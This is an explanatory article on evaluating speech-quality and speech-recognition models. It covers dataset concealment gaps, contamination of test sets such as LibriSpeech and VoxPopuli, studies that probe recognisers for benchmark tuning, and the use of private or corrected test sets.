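The versatility gap is the drop in correlation when a model is trained on many corpora instead of only the test corpus. It can be negative if the other corpora help. The concealment gap is the further drop when the test corpus is left out of training. If the correlation is 0.90 for a model trained only on the test corpus, 0.85 for one trained on all the corpora, and 0.70 for one trained on all but the test corpus, the versatility gap is 0.05 and the concealment gap is 0.15.

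#### Ratings that shift between listening tests

Listeners who rate recordings for speech-quality corpora judge each one partly by comparison with the others in the same session. Pieper and Voran give the example of a file that gets an average rating of 3.0 in one listening test and 3.8 in another. A model trained on the ratings from both tests would receive two different labels for the same recording.

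The shift also affects scoring. If every rating in a new corpus is 0.8 points higher, a model's average error rises by up to 0.8 points even though it ranks the recordings just as well. The procedure uses correlation because a constant shift doesn't change it.

To deal with the shift in training, Pieper and Voran add a small component called the Aligner, which they had developed earlier. The main model estimates quality on the scale of a chosen reference corpus. The Aligner takes the name of the recording's corpus as input and converts the estimate to that corpus's scale before it is compared with the listeners' rating. The main model then no longer has to fit differences that come only from the listening test.

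They tested this on nine corpora with three models. MOSNet is an older network with 1.4 million parameters, NISQA has 218,000, and the third model adds a single layer to wav2vec 2.0 and has 94 million. The Aligner has only about 1,000 parameters. It significantly improved the global wav2vec 2.0 model on seven of the nine corpora and the global NISQA model on five, but it did not improve MOSNet. On nine other corpora not used in the procedure, it improved NISQA on eight and the wav2vec 2.0 model on five.

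#### What the gaps revealed

The individual models ranked as expected, with wav2vec 2.0 first and MOSNet last. NISQA performed almost as well when trained on all nine corpora together, and this global version beat the much larger wav2vec 2.0 model on five of them. The wav2vec 2.0 model did better than NISQA on corpora it had not trained on. A developer who will always have labelled data from the intended source might therefore prefer NISQA, and one who expects new sources might prefer wav2vec 2.0.

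The clearest success was on a corpus of 58,709 rated recordings of telephone and internet calls. The individual wav2vec 2.0 model's predictions correlated at 0.83 with the ratings, and those of the concealed model, which had trained on none of these recordings, correlated at 0.81. A developer who already had the other eight corpora would have gained only 0.02 in correlation by collecting this one. Several of those eight contain noise, packet loss or speech codecs, so the calls were probably less unfamiliar to the concealed model than their name suggests.

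The individual model was trained on exactly this kind of recording, so unfamiliar data explains little of the gap between 0.83 and a perfect 1. Each file has fewer than five ratings on average, so the average ratings are noisy and no model could predict them perfectly.

At the other extreme, the corpus of speech from neural codecs has the largest concealment gap for NISQA and the second largest for wav2vec 2.0. None of the other eight corpora concentrates on such speech. A developer can use a large gap like this to identify what kind of recording the rest of the collection lacks.

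### Choosing between the two methods

The two methods measure overlapping quantities. The versatility and concealment gaps add up to ρ_I − ρ_C, the difference in score between a model trained on the corpus itself and one trained on all the other corpora. This is a difference gap, except that the second model is trained on many corpora instead of one. Dataset Concealment has no hardness gap, but comparing the individual models' scores on two corpora gives the same information if the score means the same thing on both.

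The method of Müller and colleagues suits a developer with one finished detector and one new source on which it fails. Besides the detector, it requires only a reference model and a labelled training set from the new source. The developer can use that same training set to reduce a large difference gap. More data of the same kind may not reduce a large hardness gap, but longer recordings or a better network might.

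Dataset Concealment suits a developer who is still choosing a design and has several corpora to train on. With nine corpora, it requires training 19 models, not counting repeats. It estimates how well the final model will perform on an unfamiliar corpus, while still letting that model train on all the data. Pieper and Voran confirmed on the nine further corpora that the models ranked in the order predicted by the concealment gaps.

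For deepfake detection or clinical screening, AUC could replace the correlation, since it also ignores a constant shift in the scores. The artefact problem remains in both methods, because individual and reference models can both rely on a hum or a platform's compression. A concealed model can't learn artefacts found only in the corpus it leaves out, but it may learn some that the other corpora share with it. If the individual model does much better than the concealed one, the developer should therefore check for artefacts by running the individual model on the silent parts of the recordings before paying for more data.

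## Public test sets that models have been tuned to

Few well-known public corpora are still independent tests of speech recognisers, because most developers evaluate on the same ones, such as LibriSpeech and VoxPopuli, a collection of speeches in the European Parliament. Even without training on the test recordings, a developer can spoil such a test by training on the rest of the corpus or on other data with the same sources or transcription conventions.

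Choosing between versions of a model by their test scores also makes the reported score too optimistic. If chance shifts each version's WER by about 0.3 points, the best-scoring of 20 equally good versions will look about 0.6 points better than it is.

### A Swiss German test set

*Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (Akeret, 2026) shows how large the effect of training on the test set can be. The test set has 5,750 utterances in dialect with reference transcripts in Standard German, so each reference is a translation, and several wordings are usually correct.

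| Recogniser | Fine-tuning data | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | None | 28.56% |
| Akeret's model | 1,367 hours from other sources | 25.60% |
| Michaud's published model | About 870 hours plus the test set | 17.50% |
| Akeret's control | The test set only | 13.88% |

The control's score comes from 200 easier utterances, on which the original Whisper has an error rate of 25.68%, so training on the test set nearly halved the error.

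Much of that gain probably comes from matching the test set's wording. When Akeret sorted the errors of the model trained on separate data, 10.7 of its 25.6 points of error came from transcripts with the right content in different words. A recogniser that has learned the test set's phrasing can avoid those errors without recognising the dialect any better.

Akeret's own result isn't fully independent of the test set either. Akeret trained the model on separate data but checked it on the test set during training and reported the best of four full scores, which ranged from 25.60% to 26.39%. The resulting bias is under a percentage point.

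Evaluators often can't find out what data other people's models were trained on. *PazaBench* (2026), a benchmark of speech recognition in African languages, therefore recommends treating its scores only as comparisons between models. Even a comparison is unfair if some models were trained on the test recordings and others weren't.

### Test transcripts in language-model decoders

Many recent recognisers use a large language model as the decoder. At least six of the ten best English recognisers that Srivastav and colleagues listed in March 2026 had one. Such a decoder was pretrained on a huge amount of text, which may include the test transcripts. LibriSpeech consists of audiobooks from Project Gutenberg, and many Common Voice volunteers read sentences from Wikipedia. Both websites are standard sources of training text for language models.

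Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues searched for test sentences in the Pile, a public text collection that developers have used to train several language models (*Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, 2025). Its books contain 62% of the utterances in LibriSpeech's development and test sets (6,873 of 11,126), and its Wikipedia articles contain 32% of those in the English Common Voice sets (10,388 of 32,796).

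To measure the effect, they trained pairs of language models from scratch on equal amounts of text, mixing 82 books containing LibriSpeech test sentences into the text for one model of each pair. Checking whether existing language models assigned higher probability to the leaked sentences would not have been enough. A simple model trained on neither the leaked sentences nor the others also assigned the leaked ones higher probability, so those sentences were easier to begin with.

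The models that had trained on the books gave the leaked sentences a higher probability. Adding 82 books from LibriSpeech's training set instead had only a small effect, so the increase came not just from training on more books.

Tseng and colleagues then built recognisers by connecting each language model in the largest pair (6.9 billion parameters) to the same speech encoder. The table gives WERs averaged over five training runs.

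| LibriSpeech test set | Sentences | Decoder without the books | Decoder with the books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Not leaked | 3.96% | 3.61% |
| Clean | Leaked | 3.94% | 3.50% |
| Other (harder recordings) | Not leaked | 6.88% | 6.89% |
| Other (harder recordings) | Leaked | 6.85% | 6.97% |

On the clean set, the error fell almost as much on sentences that had not leaked as on those that had, and on the harder set it didn't fall at all. Transcript contamination therefore gave these recognisers no clear advantage in WER, although the decoders still gave leaked sentences a higher probability.

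The result may not hold for newer decoders, because these language models trained on 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about a tenth of the Pile, and the leaked books appeared only once. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 text benchmarks and found that some public language models can reproduce whole test questions and their reference answers. A decoder that had memorised a transcript that well could fill in words that are unclear in the audio.

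Checks for overlap with training data can also miss test recordings. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) notes that speech researchers mostly compare text, and that automatic transcripts of web audio are often wrong. A test recording could therefore be in the training data with a transcript that doesn't match the reference.

### Three probes for benchmark optimisation

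In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (August 2026) tested for tuning without needing to know the training data. They define benchmark optimisation as gains in reported performance that come from features of the benchmark and not from better transcription in general. The researchers work at Hume AI, which sells voice models, but none of the 11 open recognisers they tested were Hume's. They tested the recognisers on VoxPopuli and LibriSpeech, using cases where the sound alone does not lead to the reference transcript.

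One probe uses errors in VoxPopuli's reference transcripts. If a speaker says "Thank you, Mr President" and the reference has only "Mr President", a faithful recogniser should include the thanks. To find these errors, the researchers ran four recognisers that are accurate at the level of individual speech sounds, and flagged every place where all four contradicted the reference in the same way. They found 1,113 errors in 745 clips, affecting about 3% of the reference words. In a subset corrected by hand, people had also corrected 93% of the flagged errors. The four recognisers were also among the 11 under test, so the researchers scored each one only on errors flagged by the other three.

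Another probe silences a number in the recording, along with 0.12 seconds on either side and any repetition of the number elsewhere in the clip. A recogniser should rarely output exactly the missing number. The rest of the sentence can make some numbers easy to guess, so Lebryk and colleagues also calculated what they call the audio lift:

audio lift = [log p(number | clip) − log p(number | silence)] / number of characters

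Here p is the probability the recogniser gives to the correct number, either with only the number silenced or with the whole clip silenced. A positive lift means that something in the remaining sound made the number more probable.

The third probe uses pairs of spellings that sound the same. VoxPopuli's references always use "Mr" and LibriSpeech's always use "Mister", while "anyone" and "any one" both occur within LibriSpeech. For each pair, the researchers measured how often the recogniser matched the reference for each spelling, and they call the lower of the two rates the switch rate. A recogniser that always writes "Mister" is right every time on LibriSpeech and never on VoxPopuli, so its switch rate is 0. Random choice gives about 50%, and a rate above that means the recogniser adapts its spelling to the clip.

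### How often the recognisers copied the references

The six recognisers with the lowest VoxPopuli WERs, 5.4% to 5.8%, reproduced 18% to 30% of the errors in the reference transcripts. Those with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%. Copying an error lowers the WER, so some link between the two numbers is inevitable. The reference errors affect about 3% of the words, so copying 30% of them lowers the WER by roughly 0.9 points, more than the 0.7-point gap between the two groups. Copied errors could therefore account for much of the leading group's advantage.

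Using only human corrections gave nearly the same ranking of recognisers, so the choice of the four flagging recognisers doesn't seem to explain the result. The rates were higher (38% to 52% for the leading six and 7% to 19% for the others), partly because the human corrections include many formatting changes.

The evidence from silencing numbers in the audio is more mixed. On LibriSpeech, the strongest recognisers recovered up to about 40% of the numbers. On VoxPopuli, Cohere Transcribe recovered 18.5%, compared with 7.4% on new recordings from the same parliament. Most other recognisers recovered only a few percent on both sets.

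The audio lift gives clearer evidence for Cohere Transcribe. It averaged 1.52 on real VoxPopuli clips and 0.54 when a synthetic voice read the same sentences. At those averages, the remaining sound makes a four-character number such as "2011" about 440 times as probable in the real clip and 9 times as probable in the synthetic one. Because the words were the same, the difference must come from the voice or the recording. Synthetic speech doesn't seem to lower the lift in general, since Whisper's rose from 0.70 on the real clips to 1.01 on the synthetic ones.

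On the spelling probe, six of the 11 recognisers had a switch rate significantly above 50% for "Mr" and "Mister", and eight exceeded 50% for "anyone" and "any one". This is the weakest sign of tuning, because recognisers could switch spellings for other reasons. A parliament sounds very different from an audiobook, and "Mr President" is a reasonable spelling in parliamentary speech. For "any one", old-fashioned wording elsewhere in the sentence could also point a decoder to the older spelling.

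The probes don't all identify the same recognisers, so a recogniser that passes one may still fail another. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, July 2026) reported the same disagreement for an earlier version of the tests.

### Voices, clip length and added audio

In one VoxPopuli clip, the reference transcript leaves out an audible "Thank you" before "Mr President". *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, the companion post by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, gives the recognisers' transcripts for several versions of this clip. Six of the 11 recognisers omitted "Thank you" on the original recording, and five omitted it with a clone of the same speaker's voice. Only one omitted it with the cloned voice of someone who spoke in the European Parliament in June 2026, after all the recognisers had finished training. None omitted it with a generic synthetic voice.

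The table gives the share of reference errors in VoxPopuli that each recogniser reproduced. For the short window, the researchers kept only the affected words, one word on either side and a quarter of a second at each end. In another test, they appended eight seconds of unrelated conversation to the whole clip. The last column covers the real parliamentary recordings from June 2026, which have their own reference errors.

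| Recogniser | Full clip | Short window | Conversation appended | New recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 13% | 6% | 12% |
| Canary-Qwen (NVIDIA) | 23% | 12% | 5% | 15% |
| Granite Speech (IBM) | 21% | 12% | 20% | 12% |
| Higgs Audio (Boson AI) | 21% | 12% | 3% | 17% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal (Microsoft) | 19% | 9% | 5% | 19% |
| Parakeet TDT (NVIDIA) | 18% | 8% | 6% | 12% |
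| Qwen3-ASR (Alibaba) | 9% | 9% | 4% | 9% |
| Moonshine Streaming | 6% | 7% | 4% | 10% |
| Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | 4% | 5% | 3% | 13% |
| Kimi-Audio (Moonshot) | 3% | 6% | 4% | 14% |
| Whisper large-v3 (OpenAI) | 2% | 5% | 2% | 7% |

Cutting the clip to a short window roughly halved the rate for the leading six models. They could evidently recognize the words, since they transcribed them more faithfully with less audio, so the surrounding sound must have pushed their output towards the reference.

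Models tuned to a public test set can copy errors in its reference transcripts, which complicates short-utterance tests built from public corpora. For example, an evaluator might cut VoxPopuli clips from ten seconds to two and score them against the original references. If a recogniser copies the reference errors on the long clips but not on the short ones, its WER rises even though its transcripts are now closer to the speech, and the evaluator would blame the shorter duration. Scoring both lengths against corrected references avoids this.

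Five of the leading six models also copied far fewer errors when conversation followed the clip. The same five copied 4 to 10 percentage points more errors when synthetic speech in the voices of the new parliamentary speakers was followed by eight seconds of VoxPopuli speech than when it was followed by eight seconds of other speech. Adding conversation or VoxPopuli speech hardly changed Granite's results.

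Adding background noise removed most of the copying for Canary-Qwen, Parakeet and Higgs but not for Cohere, Granite and Phi-4. Models tuned to public recordings can therefore still have an advantage on a benchmark made by adding noise to those recordings.

The gap between the two groups is much smaller on the new recordings. On VoxPopuli, the leading six reproduced 18% to 30% of the reference errors and the others 2% to 9%, but on the new recordings the ranges were 12% to 19% and 7% to 14%. The rate didn't fall at all for Phi-4, and it rose for several recognisers that had low rates on VoxPopuli. Recognisers evidently tend to make some of these errors anyway, so a rate of about 10% is not by itself a sign of tuning.

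#### Removing the cue inside the recogniser

Lebryk and colleagues also looked for the cue inside the encoder:

1. They made two versions of 22 new parliamentary clips, one followed by VoxPopuli speech and the other by audiobook speech.
2. They measured the average difference in the encoder's output for the original part of the clips, whose sound was the same in both versions.
3. They removed this component from one encoder layer while the recogniser processed real VoxPopuli clips.

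The share of copied errors fell from 30% to 4% for Cohere, from 23% to 2% for Canary-Qwen and from 18% to 1% for Parakeet. Removing a random component of the same size did not have this effect. The edit raised WER against the original references but lowered it by 25% to 40% against references corrected by the four flagging recognisers. The edited recognisers therefore transcribed VoxPopuli more accurately but would have ranked lower against the original references.

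The method worked only partly for Granite and had no effect on Phi-4. Higgs produced garbled output when the change was strong enough to have an effect. In those models, the behaviour may depend more on the decoder. When the researchers asked Phi-4 to translate the clips that open with "Thank you, Mr President" into Spanish, the thanks appeared in 61% of the translations, but in none of the model's English transcripts of the full clips.

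### What in training causes the copying

The study doesn't establish how the recognisers learned to copy the references. Developers may have accidentally trained on the test recordings, or kept the model versions with the best benchmark scores. They may also have trained on VoxPopuli's training set, which was probably transcribed in the same way, for example by leaving out thanks.

Speaker overlap between the training and test sets doesn't explain the elevated rates of reproduced errors. In the version of VoxPopuli on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training set. But the recognisers with elevated rates reproduced 22% of the errors for those speakers and 26% for the rest.

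Lebryk and colleagues point out that most of the recognisers with the highest rates trained on less than a million hours of speech, while Qwen3 trained on 40 million. The same small amount of VoxPopuli would be a larger share of a smaller training set. But there are only 11 recognisers, and they differ in many other ways.

The weaker copying with new speakers doesn't prove that a recogniser memorised test speakers either. The new recordings were made years after VoxPopuli's, so the microphones or audio compression may have changed, and a voice clone can keep some of the sound of its source recording. The results on silenced numbers are harder to explain by learned habits alone, because Cohere and Canary-Qwen recovered significantly more of these numbers from real VoxPopuli clips than from new parliamentary voices reading the same sentences.

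Hume has a commercial interest in the subject and publishes its own benchmark with private recordings, but the code is public, so other researchers can check the results. Hugging Face, which runs the Open ASR Leaderboard, has since added a "Benchmark fitting" tab with results from the reference-error and spelling probes.

### Fresh recordings

Lebryk and colleagues built a fresh counterpart to LibriSpeech from 2026 audiobook recordings by 14 readers who started recording only after all the recognisers had finished training. Such a test may no longer be unseen once the next generation of models trains on newer data, so evaluators have to keep collecting new recordings.

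Following the original procedure also reproduces the original flaws. The new parliamentary references leave out thanks, as VoxPopuli's do, so a recogniser that has learned to leave them out can still benefit.

A new recording can also contain text that language models were trained on, such as a 2026 audiobook of a much older book. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026), a study of West Frisian, avoided this by building a new speech dataset from text that was not public. Using such text is especially important for small languages, because researchers reuse the same few text sources.

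### Private test sets

In May 2026, the Open ASR Leaderboard added 11 private test sets, with about 30 hours of English speech from two data companies, Appen and DataoceanAI. The sets cover read and conversational speech with American, British, Australian, Canadian and Indian accents (Hugging Face, *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard*, 2026). The leaderboard shows only averages over several sets, so that developers cannot tune a model to one accent or supplier.

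Appen (2026) reports that IBM's Granite Speech 4.1 2B ranked first on the public data, with a WER of 5.33%. With the private sets included, Zoom's Scribe v1 rose three places to first, with 6.24%, and Granite fell to second. On the private data alone, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B was best, with 8.46%.

The smaller Qwen3-ASR had one of the lower copying rates in Hume's study, which fits the idea that recognisers less tuned to public data do better on private data. But the private sets also contain accents and speaking styles that the public sets lack, so a change in rank may reflect that difference rather than tuning.

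Private data also have drawbacks. Nobody outside can check the transcripts for errors, and only the organiser can run the test. Testing a commercial service also means sending it the recordings. A reader commenting on Hugging Face's announcement pointed out that both suppliers of its private sets also sell speech data to developers of recognisers. Hugging Face asked them not to sell the test recordings, but similar data from the same supplier could still help a model. It therefore uses two suppliers and leaves the private sets out of the default average.

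A private set also takes a lot of work to make. For *AA-AgentTalk*, a test of speech directed at voice assistants, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reviewed about 1,300 recordings, kept 469 and checked every transcript by hand. The participants read prepared prompts aloud, so even this set doesn't measure how well a recogniser handles spontaneous requests.

### Corrected transcripts and several corpora

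When reference transcripts are corrected, models no longer score better by copying their errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* (2026) describes how the firm hand-corrected the transcripts of 628 VoxPopuli clips and six long earnings calls. The average WER fell by 3.5 points on VoxPopuli and 5.6 on the calls.

The correction affected recognisers differently. On VoxPopuli, Whisper large-v3 improved by 5.1 points, while Google's Chirp 2 got 1.4 points worse. Mistral's Voxtral Small was among the three best on the corrected clips, although its average on the public leaderboard had put it outside the top ten.

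Artificial Analysis dropped the AMI meeting recordings because correcting their transcripts would have required too many judgement calls. It published the transcripts it did correct, so developers can now tune to those as well.

Using several corpora makes it easier to notice when a model scores unusually well on one of them. Srivastav and colleagues rely on this, and in each track they include at least one dataset whose licence forbids commercial use, which should discourage companies from training on it. These measures give only partial protection, because developers can ignore a licence, and if a model were tuned to all the corpora, no single score would stand out. The spelling probe suggests that some recognisers can already tell LibriSpeech from VoxPopuli and follow the conventions of each.
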